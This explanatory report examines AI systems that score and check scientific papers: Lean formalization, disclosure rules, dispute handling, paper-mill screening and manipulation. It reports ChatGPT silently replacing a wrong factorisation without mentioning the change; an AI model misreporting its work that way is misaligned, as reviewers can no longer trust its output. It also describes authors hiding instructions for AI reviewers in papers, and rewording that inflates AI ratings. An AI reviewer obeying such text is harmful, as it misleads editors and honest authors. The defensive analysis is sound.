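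Repeated runs help distinguish real changes in score from chance. If single scores typically vary by 0.05, an average of ten varies by about 0.016 (0.05 / √10), and the difference between two such averages varies by about 0.022. A change of 0.02 could therefore easily be chance, while a change of 0.09 is about four times the typical variation.

This kind of test has two weaknesses. If the model's training data included the paper, its output may still reflect a passage that the developer has deleted, so recent or invented papers work better. Editing can also make a paper contradict itself. A p-value that was right for 2,000 pupils will look odd if the developer changes the sample to 100, and the model's output may change because of the contradiction instead of the smaller sample. A developer should run the test on a few hundred claims before drawing conclusions about a system, and add the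 results to the "checks run" field.

### Google DeepMind's Formal Papers

In mathematics, software can check an argument completely once someone has written it in a formal language. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, released in December 2026, is a collection of mathematics and computer science papers that AI, mostly Gemini 4, has rewritten in Lean, one such language. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026) cites an outside count of 27,939 papers on December 5, while miho, in *Google DeepMind obrací role a nechává AI prověřovat lidskou matematiku*, gives 25,031. The plan covers work from before 1500 to the present, but Noles (2026), in *DeepMind turned 28,000 papers into code*, found that 94% of the papers date from 2020 or later and that 19 of the 42 repositories still contain only a licence and a short description.

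A small program called the Lean kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from the definitions, the assumptions and the earlier steps. Authors can skip a step by writing "sorry" in its place, but none of the proofs in the collection does so. However, some proofs use famous results that nobody has yet written in Lean. The project calls these megatheorems and adds them as axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. A theorem that depends on a megatheorem is proved only if the megatheorem is true and the AI has stated it correctly. Each paper's record lists the megatheorems it uses.

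The kernel checks the proof of a theorem, but not whether that theorem is the one in the paper. *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), a Chinese news report on the project by 新智元, compares this to a pupil who copies a question wrongly and then solves the wrong question perfectly. The working contains no error, but it doesn't answer what the teacher asked. Google DeepMind warns on the project's page that people still need to check whether the formal statements match the originals. Its sister project *Formal Conjectures*, which collects unsolved problems in Lean, relies on human review for the same reason.

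### How often translations change the meaning

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. The researchers' own agent, built on GPT-5.2, produced valid Lean for 87.2% of the statements, but two AI judges accepted the translations of only 57.7% of the 227 as having the same meaning as the original. Human reviewers checked all 67 valid translations that the judges rejected and confirmed that 54 were wrong.

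Newer models do far better. When GPT-5.2 judged translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, it rejected 54 that were valid Lean, but a second review found a real error in only 4 of them, less than 1% of the 454 translations. The true error rate is probably somewhat higher, because the second review covered only the rejected translations, and one of the two models reviewing them was Opus 5.5, which was partly judging its own work. Research papers may also be harder to translate than textbooks, because a theorem can depend on conventions and definitions from many pages earlier.

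Even when a Lean proof states the same theorem as a written proof, its argument may differ, so valid Lean code does not show that the written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for the argument in Lean. The proof relied on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and returned a valid proof.

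Bastounis and colleagues found similar gaps in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Lean code proves the main theorem, but some of its intermediate results differ from those in the paper. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem requires five, so Lean has verified something weaker than the paper states. They conclude that the Lean code can't show that the written proof is right, though they don't say the proof is wrong. They also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than problems that no computer program can solve. That rules out a perfect automatic translator, but doesn't show how often good ones fail.

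*Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) proposes splitting a written proof into segments so that each can be matched with a formal step. This matters to someone auditing a paper's own argument. A reader who only wants to use the theorem doesn't need it, because any valid proof will do.

### Side-by-side text and review labels

The project's website shows each statement from the paper next to its Lean version, with links to the definitions that the Lean version uses. The kernel has already checked the proof, so the reader only has to compare the two statements and their definitions. The reader still has to be able to read Lean and know the subject. For example, if a paper calls a function "smooth", the reader has to know whether people in that field mean it has one derivative or infinitely many.

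According to 新智元, each paper's record also has two status labels. "Agent-reviewed" means that an AI agent has reviewed the record, and "not-contacted" means that the project hasn't yet contacted the paper's authors, who are best placed to spot a misreading. A reader could easily take "agent-reviewed" to mean that a human has audited the record. Since AI models share many of their mistakes, a review by a second agent is weaker evidence than a review by a mathematician.

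### What the 1,109 "refuted" marks mean

When Gemini 4 couldn't prove a statement, it sometimes looked for a counterexample and had Lean check it. If it found one, the record got a section called "Refuted Key Results". Noles reports that 1,109 records have such a section, or 4.0% of the total (2.1% of mathematics papers and 5.9% of computer science papers).

In these cases Lean has verified that the formal statement is false. The paper's statement is false too if the two match, but the AI may have mistranslated it, missed a condition stated elsewhere, misunderstood a convention or used an old version of the paper. Google DeepMind warns users not to treat a discrepancy as an error in the paper.

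Even a very accurate translator could produce a large share of the marks. Suppose each paper has five key results and the AI mistranslates 1% of them. About 4.9% of papers, or roughly 1,370 of the 27,939, would then contain at least one mistranslated key result. That is more than the number of marks, though translation errors probably don't explain all of them, because not every mistranslation makes a true statement false. Other Lean-based checkers also raise false alarms. *LeanSide* (2026), a system that checks proofs people write in ordinary language, marked 11 of 56 fully correct proofs as containing an error.

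Some of the objections look serious, and others are small.

| Paper | The AI's objection | Did it offer a repair? |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian learning | The proof assumes that a loss function reaches its minimum, but some only get closer and closer to it | Yes, by adding a condition |
| Quantum computing, 2026 | Four discrepancies in the statements and setup | Yes, and the algorithm and its complexity stay the same |
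| Ergodic theory, *Journal of Modern Dynamics*, 2025 | Averages that should approach 1 have a real part that stays at ½ | For this problem, but not for several others |
| Computational complexity, ICALP 2026 | A rule that should strengthen a proof system already follows from the existing rules | No |

新智元 describes the first two and miho describes the others. A mathematician would settle the first by looking for a sentence in the paper that rules out such loss functions, perhaps by limiting them to a closed and bounded range. If that sentence is there, the AI missed it; otherwise, the authors left out a condition and should add it.

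At least one author has confirmed an objection. The AI had found a faulty step, which peer reviewers had missed, in his proof of a lemma in a 2018 paper. The lemma was true, and the step was easy to fix. A project like this can therefore be very useful to authors even though its list of "refuted" papers is unsafe to quote. *FaithSieve* (2026), a system for grading written proofs, sensibly treats a formal result as strong evidence only when the result concerns the right step and states it faithfully.

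### What evidence reviewers have to disclose

The most detailed disclosure guidance for AI that reads studies comes from medicine. It is called RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis), a set of voluntary recommendations for everyone involved in evidence reviews, including software developers. According to a presentation at the National Academies, people from Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration and a group on automating reviews started it, and more than 30 authors from other organisations later joined. Cochrane's training material lists three RAISE papers, on general recommendations, building and evaluating tools, and choosing and using tools.

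Four organisations that publish reviews turned it into a joint policy in November 2025. Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025), in *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis*, write that authors should declare any AI that makes or suggests a judgement. This includes deciding which studies are eligible, extracting data, rating bias and applying GRADE. Authors don't generally need to declare help with spelling or grammar. A declaration should give:

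- the tool's name, its version and the date of use
- what the authors used it for and which steps it affected
- evidence that it is sound and suits this particular review
- its limitations, and any interest the authors have in it

Authors should also plan their use of AI in the review's protocol, and they remain responsible for the result. The organisations' journals can enforce the statement by rejecting reviews that don't follow it, although it isn't law. They have no similar way to enforce its requirements for software developers, such as publishing test results and known biases.

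An author could follow most of this advice with one paragraph in the methods section. Flemyng and colleagues ask for the model's instructions and outputs only "wherever possible and practical". A reader of the heart pill review might therefore learn that software had extracted the data but be unable to find out which numbers it copied from the third trial. A provenance record for each judgement would identify those numbers.

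### Journals, funders and medicines regulators

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which require authors to disclose AI assistance when they submit a paper and don't allow a chatbot to be an author. These rules mostly concern how authors write their own papers and have little to do with scoring other people's.

Funders' rules tend to focus on confidentiality. Since 2023, the US National Institutes of Health has barred its peer reviewers from using generative AI to analyse grant applications. That rule doesn't stop an agency from using the same software to score published papers.

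Medicines regulators have published non-binding guidance on AI. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance of January 2025 covers AI that produces information for decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. A company defines the question and the AI's role in answering it, then assesses the risk based on how much the AI's output influences the decision and how bad a wrong decision would be. It tests and documents the model according to that risk. The European Medicines Agency took a similar risk-based approach in a 2024 paper, and the two agencies published shared principles in January 2026. A company that doesn't follow the guidance has to persuade the regulator in some other way that its evidence is reliable.

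### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding, but its strictest duties apply only to high-risk systems, which usually don't include software that scores published papers. The Act classifies systems mainly by their use, and its list of high-risk uses covers areas such as employment, education, policing, migration and access to essential services, but not judging scientific evidence. The ministry's use of a score to decide on the text-message scheme is therefore very unlikely to count as high-risk. The Act also exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but a vendor that sells its software to ministries shouldn't rely on that exemption.

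The same software could become high-risk if used differently. A university that promoted researchers based on their replicability scores would be using AI to evaluate employees, which is on the list of high-risk uses. Software that reads trials and recommends a treatment for an individual patient may count as a medical device, and many AI medical devices are high-risk. A tool that helps a panel review trials of the heart pill usually wouldn't be high-risk, because its output isn't about a particular patient.

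High-risk systems must keep automatic logs, come with instructions that describe their accuracy and limits, and allow effective human oversight. The Act specifically requires that overseers be made aware of automation bias. None of these duties applies yet. As The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

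Whatever the risk, an organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest also has to disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A ministry that published automatic summaries of scored claims would probably have to label them as AI-generated or have an editor approve them.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Is it binding? |
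|---|---|---|
| RAISE | Everyone involved in evidence reviews | No |
| Joint position statement | Authors publishing with the four organisations | Only as journal policy |
| Medical journal editors' recommendations | Authors submitting to journals that follow them | Only as journal policy |
| US National Institutes of Health ban | Its own peer reviewers | Yes |
| Medicines regulators' guidance | Companies developing medicines | No |
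| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Listed uses and regulated products | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, labelling of AI text | Publishers of unreviewed AI text on public matters | Yes |

The official would not get the record for the text-message claim under any of these rules, so the ministry should require it in the contract. Before signing, the ministry can ask the vendor for complete records of five claims from papers its staff know well. If the vendor can't produce the evidence or the model version behind a score from last month, it won't be able to investigate a mistake next year. The contract should also give the ministry's auditors access to the instructions, even if the vendor keeps them from the public to make the scores harder to manipulate.

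## Publishing scores, handling disputes and resisting manipulation

A wrong score or flag does the most harm when it is published before a person has checked it. The safest order is to show each result to the paper's authors first, have a person settle any dispute, and then publish only the results that hold up. Publishing scores also gives authors a reason to tailor their writing to the software. In experiments, rewording papers without changing their science raised their ratings from AI reviewers.

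### Who sees the result first

The least harmful option is to send a result only to the authors, before they submit the paper. The preprint site bioRxiv now offers this through an automated review platform, Reviewer3, according to the peer review newsletter Scalene, and Google's Deep Review serves the same purpose. Authors can ignore false alarms and fix real errors before anyone relies on the paper.

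Results can also go to journal editors. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University told a Chinese newspaper that an AI tool had inserted an invented reference into a commentary he was writing (林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*). He missed it when he checked his references, but the journal's editor queried it. Errors are much harder to remove after publication. Topaz's team later screened about 2.5 million biomedical papers for invented references, and journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the papers that contained them.

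Times Higher Education's *Google DeepMind and Springer Nature to create AI peer review tool* (2026) reports that the two companies are developing a peer review assistant for editors. An editor can check what such a tool flags, but authors can correct the tool's mistakes only if the editor tells them what it flagged. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, describe a cautious trial at EMNLP 2026, a language technology conference. Authors who opted in saw the AI reviews only after they had replied to the human ones, and then rated the AI reviews' accuracy. The AI reviews did not affect acceptance decisions, so the organisers could measure mistakes in them without those mistakes causing any paper to be rejected.

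Selling results to subscribers is riskier, because the authors may never learn that a score exists. A drug company that drops a line of research because of a wrong score has no reason to tell the scientists whose work was scored.

The most visible public release so far came from QED Science (2026), a company that scored 57,455 bioRxiv preprints for originality and validity and named the top 574 "The 1%". Spichak (2026) reports in *Can AI Judge Study Quality?* that the company doesn't charge researchers but sells insights to industry. Blekhman objects in *My Peer Review of The 1%* that scientists had not agreed to commercial scoring when they posted their preprints and had no way to opt out.

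| Who sees the result | Who can correct a mistake | Who is harmed by one |
|---|---|---|
| Authors, before submission | The authors | The authors, who lose some time |
| Editors | The editor, and the authors if the editor tells them | Honest authors whose paper the journal delays or rejects |
| Paying users | The vendor, if a customer notices | Customers, and authors who don't know about the score |
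| Everyone | The publisher of the score, though copies will remain elsewhere | Authors, their co-authors and readers |

Private release also has a drawback. If the authors ignore a correct flag and publish anyway, nobody else learns of the problem. A ministry that finds a serious error in a published trial should eventually make the error public.

### The screening of 2.6 million cancer papers

Paper mills are businesses that fabricate research papers and sell them to people who want to be listed as authors. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) describes software trained to recognise papers whose titles and abstracts resemble those of known mill products. The software uses BERT, a language model far smaller than those behind today's chatbots, to score each sentence, and it flags papers based on their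 average score.

The researchers used 2,202 retracted cancer papers that Retraction Watch, which tracks retractions, had labelled as paper mill products, and 2,202 papers they presumed to be genuine. They trained the model on 70% of the total, used 17.5% to tune it and kept the rest for testing. They also tested it on papers that independent experts who look for manipulated images suspected of coming from mills.

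| Test | Mill papers flagged | Presumed genuine papers not flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 551 papers kept back from training | 87% | 96% | 91% |
| 6,194 papers, with mill papers from the image experts | 87% | 99% | 93% |

The model then flagged 261,245 of 2,647,471 cancer papers published from 1999 to 2024, or 9.9%. Scancar and colleagues state that flagging is "a statistical screen, not an attribution of misconduct." A flagged paper may come from a paper mill or involve some other misconduct. An honest paper may also be flagged because a mill copied its abstract, because its author imitated a mill's paper, or because the model made a mistake.

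The researchers estimate that if 10% of cancer papers came from paper mills, about 30% of the flags, or roughly 78,000 papers, would be false. With the second test's lower false-alarm rate, the share would be about 8%. But both tests may understate the false-alarm rate, because the papers presumed genuine came mostly from four leading journals, Nordic institutions and Taiwan's most cited work, and ordinary papers may look more like a mill's products.

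The researchers reported totals by country, publisher and cancer type. They did not post a list of flagged papers, though they will share it on reasonable request. Three journals now use the model to screen submissions, and none rejects a paper because of the flag alone. One researcher's university said in its announcement only that the papers "may have been produced" by paper mills (QUT, 2026). Readers could still easily remember the headline figure of 250,000 and forget that these papers are only suspected of coming from mills.

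### The Black Spatula Project and YesNoError

Two earlier projects looked for errors instead of fraud, and they released their results in opposite ways. The Black Spatula Project is named after a paper on black plastic kitchen utensils in which an arithmetic mistake made a chemical exposure look ten times closer to the safety limit than it was. In March 2025, the journalist Elizabeth Gibney reported in *Nature* that the project's volunteers had checked about 500 papers and were contacting authors privately. The volunteers estimated their false positives at about 10%.

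YesNoError had checked more than 37,000 papers in two months and posted its flags on a public website, many before anyone had verified them. When the researcher Nick Brown looked at 40 of the flagged papers, he found 14 false positives, or 35%. Baumann and colleagues cite this figure as unacceptably high for tools that influence reviewers. With a sample of 40, the true rate could be from about 22% to 50%. Both projects used models that are now old, so a current version of either might do much better.

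How the two projects released their findings mattered more than the difference in their error rates. A false positive from Black Spatula meant only an email for the author, while one from YesNoError stayed publicly listed next to the paper's title. Topaz told 林 that false alarms were also his team's hardest technical problem. If software wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the 125 million references his team checked, it would produce 125,000 false alarms. The team therefore had independent people verify results from the automated stages, and it reports an accuracy of 91%.

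### A fair way to handle disputes

Suppose software has flagged the group sizes in the text-message trial because they add up to 2,010 pupils instead of 2,000. A fair procedure would have five steps.

1. The organisation writes to all the authors before it shows the flag to anyone else. Writing only to the lead author could leave co-authors unaware of a problem with their own work.
2. It sends the evidence, which here is the two group sizes and the stated total, where they appear, and the assumption that no pupil belongs to both groups.
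3. The authors get a fixed time to reply, such as 30 days, with more if they have to retrieve old data. Silence doesn't count as an admission.
4. A person who knows the subject, did not build the software and does not compete with the authors decides the matter and gives reasons. The authors can appeal once, to somebody else.
5. The organisation publishes the outcome wherever the flag or score appeared, and tells everyone who received the earlier version.

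If the authors reply that one group size was a typing error and send the list of pupils, the public entry could read, "The paper has a confirmed error in a group size, which does not affect the claim. The authors have asked the journal for a correction." If the paper deliberately counts ten pupils in both groups because they changed schools, the entry should say that the flag was wrong. Deleting a published flag without comment would leave anyone who saw it believing that the trial had a problem.

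Some cases need a different order. If a trial may be harming patients, the organisation should warn the journal and the regulator at once, and say that the problem is unconfirmed. An author suspected of fraud could use the notice period to destroy evidence, so the journal or the author's institution may need to secure the data first.

The three journals that use the cancer model do not tell authors about a flag, because paper mills could use that information to change their templates. This conflicts with the first two steps. The model also can't supply the evidence needed for the second step, because its developers can't tell which features of the text led to a flag. But the journals reject a paper only after finding a serious problem by other means, such as an image that also appears in another paper. An editor can show the authors that problem and ask for a reply without mentioning the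 model's score. If the editor finds no such problem, the flag alone doesn't justify an accusation, and the paper should proceed like any other.

### What authors do when a score affects careers

If a score affects promotions or funding, authors have a reason to raise it, and the easiest way to do so may not improve the research. If the score rises with sample size, authors may run larger studies, which is an improvement. If it rises as p-values get smaller, they may try several analyses and report the one with the smallest p-value. If it rises with confident prose, they can raise it just by rewriting the paper.

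Some authors have gone further and hidden instructions in their papers for AI reviewers to give a favourable review. This is the easiest kind of manipulation to deal with, because software can search a file for hidden text and nobody has an innocent reason to include such instructions. Baumann and colleagues note that most conferences forbid the practice, and ICML 2026 rejected papers without review if it found hidden instructions in them.

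Rewording is harder to police, because authors are allowed to improve their writing, including with AI. In July 2026, *Science News* published *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026). Two studies from the same year measured the effects of rewording. Baumann and colleagues had AI models rewrite 60 conference submissions without any new experiments, then compared AI reviewers' ratings before and after. Across 24 combinations of models and instructions, the average rating rose by 0.45 on a scale from 1 to 10. Some of the rewriting made the papers worse by adding interpretations that their results did not support.

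*Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports larger average rises of 0.88 and 1.31 points for two AI reviewers, but these averages cover only the roughly 38% of papers whose ratings clearly rose. If the other papers' ratings had not changed, the average rise across all papers would have been about 0.3 to 0.5 points, close to the first study's result.

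Half a point matters near a cut-off, and near the top of a ranking, where many papers have almost the same score, but it will not turn a terrible paper into an excellent one. Baumann and colleagues found that the same rewriting raised ratings from several models, whereas an author who flatters one human reviewer gains nothing with the next. The rewritten papers also became about 6.5% more similar to one another, so scientists who all write for the same scorer may end up writing alike.

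Both studies tested general ratings of quality. Neither tested a score that predicts replication, which could be more or less easy to move.

### Which defences help

Asking the AI reviewer to be more careful does not seem to be enough. *BadScientist* (2025) tested AI reviewers on fabricated papers and found that attempts to detect the fabrications barely beat chance. Adding explicit integrity checks sometimes made acceptance more likely, and reviewers often noted a concern about a paper's integrity but recommended it anyway. *BadScientist* recommends verifying where results came from, giving integrity concerns more weight in the final score, and requiring human oversight. The second is easy to build, because ordinary software can withhold a score whenever the model reports a serious integrity concern, even if the model also recommends acceptance.

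Another defence is to give the scorer only a standard record of each claim, with the design, sample size, effect and p-value, so that authors can't raise their scores by polishing the abstract. Authors could still misreport the numbers, but that is misconduct, and arithmetic checks or a reanalysis may reveal it. QED Science says that its scores depend more on a manuscript's extracted claims and evidence than on its writing. Buyers should test any such assurance, because the model that extracts the claims still reads the prose.

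The developer can test whether wording affects the scores by rewording a few hundred papers without changing the science and measuring how far their scores move. Baumann and colleagues think that every AI system used in peer review should pass tests of this kind before it influences a decision. A buyer could set a limit in the contract, such as a maximum change of 0.02 in the average score on a scale from 0 to 1, and repeat the test with each new version of the model.

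Lowering the reward for manipulation may work better than any technical defence. Authors gain very little by inflating a score that a ministry uses only to choose which claims to replicate, but they have a strong reason to inflate it if their university also uses it for promotions.

### Should the developer publish the method?

Baumann and colleagues want conference organisers to release the instructions, model versions and other details of any AI they use, so that outsiders can look for bias. Scancar and colleagues withhold their model and code so that paper mills can't use them to evade detection. Both positions are reasonable, because a system for detecting paper mills depends more on secrecy than the AI conference organisers use.

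The cancer model detects the habits of particular businesses. If it were public, those businesses could test and revise their drafts until it stopped flagging them. Keeping it secret therefore delays evasion, though probably not for long. Secrecy protects a general AI reviewer much less. Li and colleagues found that rewording aimed at one model often raised the ratings from another, so hiding the exact model and instructions would not stop a determined author.

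Secrecy can also protect a business from criticism. QED's cofounder, Oded Rechavi, told Spichak that its code is proprietary. The computational biologist Sina Booeshaghi had criticised the company for withholding it and argued that its white paper does not show that the score measures quality. He also ran the white paper through the company's tool, which gave it 46 out of 100. Rechavi's team tested the score by sending experts 100 preprints on which it disagreed with the journal that eventually published the work. The experts reached a confident view on 70 and sided with the score on more than 64% of those. With 70 cases, the true share could be from about 53% to 75%. The score may therefore be somewhat better than journal rank when the two disagree, but the test does not support using it to rank individual scientists' work.

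A developer with a good reason for secrecy can still publish what the score predicts, where the training data came from, the error rates for each group of authors, and how far rewording moves the score. Publishing these doesn't help manipulators. Independent auditors can examine the code under a confidentiality agreement. On their site trustworthy.scientific.claims, Hussey and colleagues argue that people who judge published research with unvalidated tools don't meet the standard they apply to authors. A developer who releases neither the code nor the test results gives authors no reason to accept a flag.

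### Bias against groups of authors

The cancer model flagged 36% of papers whose first author worked in China, 20% of those from Iran and 2% of those from the United States. Paper mills may have more customers in some countries, so the gap doesn't prove bias. But the model may have learned to recognise how Chinese scientists write in English. To reduce this risk, the researchers included 101 papers from Chinese institutions and 600 from Taiwan among the examples presumed genuine.

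The researchers also offer the model's mistakes as some reassurance that it isn't biased against Chinese papers. It rarely flagged genuine papers in the tests, and 90% of the mill papers it missed came from China, compared with 47% of all the test papers. That comparison is misleading because half of the test papers were presumed genuine and came mostly from elsewhere, so Chinese papers must have made up roughly 90% of the mill papers. If the model had ignored nationality, about 90% of the mill papers it missed would still have been Chinese. The tests also included few genuine Chinese papers, so they could hardly have revealed a tendency to flag them wrongly. If the model wrongly flags 10% of genuine Chinese papers, it has flagged tens of thousands of honest ones. The researchers acknowledge that some risk of this bias remains and suggest checking more Chinese papers by hand.

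In QED's ranking, prestigious American institutions such as Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology came near the top, while African and South American research was scarce. The company says it hid the authors' names and institutions from the software. Rechavi attributes the pattern to well-funded institutions doing better research and posting more preprints. That may be true, but a model can also pick up signs of wealth, such as expensive equipment, when names and institutions are hidden. Comparing each region's share of the top 574 preprints with its share of all 57,455 would at least remove the effect of how many preprints each region posts.

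*LLM-REVal* (2025) provides more direct evidence of bias towards text written by AI. It found that AI reviewers scored AI-written papers higher than human ones, and a manual check of the largest gaps did not suggest that the AI papers were simply better. Authors who use little AI help could therefore lose out, as could those who are frank about their study's limitations. AI reviewers may also favour text from their own family of models. In Baumann and colleagues' experiment, where OpenAI models did the rewriting, OpenAI's reviewers tended to raise their ratings more than Anthropic's Claude did.

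A buyer can ask the developer to repeat the test that swapped a famous university for an unknown one, this time also changing the authors' names and style of English. The buyer should also ask for the false positive rate for each group of authors, measured on a few hundred human-verified papers per group.

### Keeping scores up to date

Every published score needs a date, because the evidence and the model will both change. An official who finds the text-message trial's score of 0.60 two years from now should be able to see that it dates from November 2026 and whether anything has changed since.

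| Event | What the publisher of the score should do |
|---|---|
| The journal retracts the paper | Replace the score with the retraction notice, and rescore every claim whose record lists the paper as evidence |
| The journal corrects the paper | Check whether the correction affects the claim, and rescore it if so |
| A new replication appears | Show its result next to the old score, and add both to the calibration history |
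| The vendor changes the model | Test the new version on claims with known outcomes before replacing any scores |
| Scores stop matching outcomes | Withdraw the affected scores and say why |

The old score should stay visible after a replication because it was a forecast. If the trial had a score of 0.60 and the replication failed, a vendor that quietly changed the score to 0.10 would appear to have predicted the failure.

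Journals leave many known problems uncorrected, so the publisher of the scores should not just wait for retractions. It should also look for new studies and reported errors at fixed intervals, and more often for claims that someone is relying on.

Scores can also go out of date when authors adapt. The number of cancer papers flagged each year peaked in 2022 and then fell slightly. Scancar and colleagues suggest that publishers may be succeeding against paper mills, that databases may not yet list all the recent papers, or that the mills may have switched to new templates after ChatGPT appeared. If the mills have switched, the model is missing more of their papers each year, and only newly confirmed examples can show that.

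The publisher should decide in advance when to withdraw scores. Suppose 40 claims that a system scored near 0.75 have since been tested by replication. If the scores are calibrated, about 30 claims should have passed. A result of 27 would be weak evidence of a problem, because calibrated scores would produce a result that low or lower almost one time in five. If only 22 passed, that chance would be about one in 200, and the publisher should withdraw every score in that range until it has recalibrated the system. The withdrawn scores should stay on the record, marked with the date and the reason. Everyone who downloaded them should be notified, since a ministry that funded a scheme because of a 0.75 score needs to know that only about 55% of tested claims with similar scores have passed.
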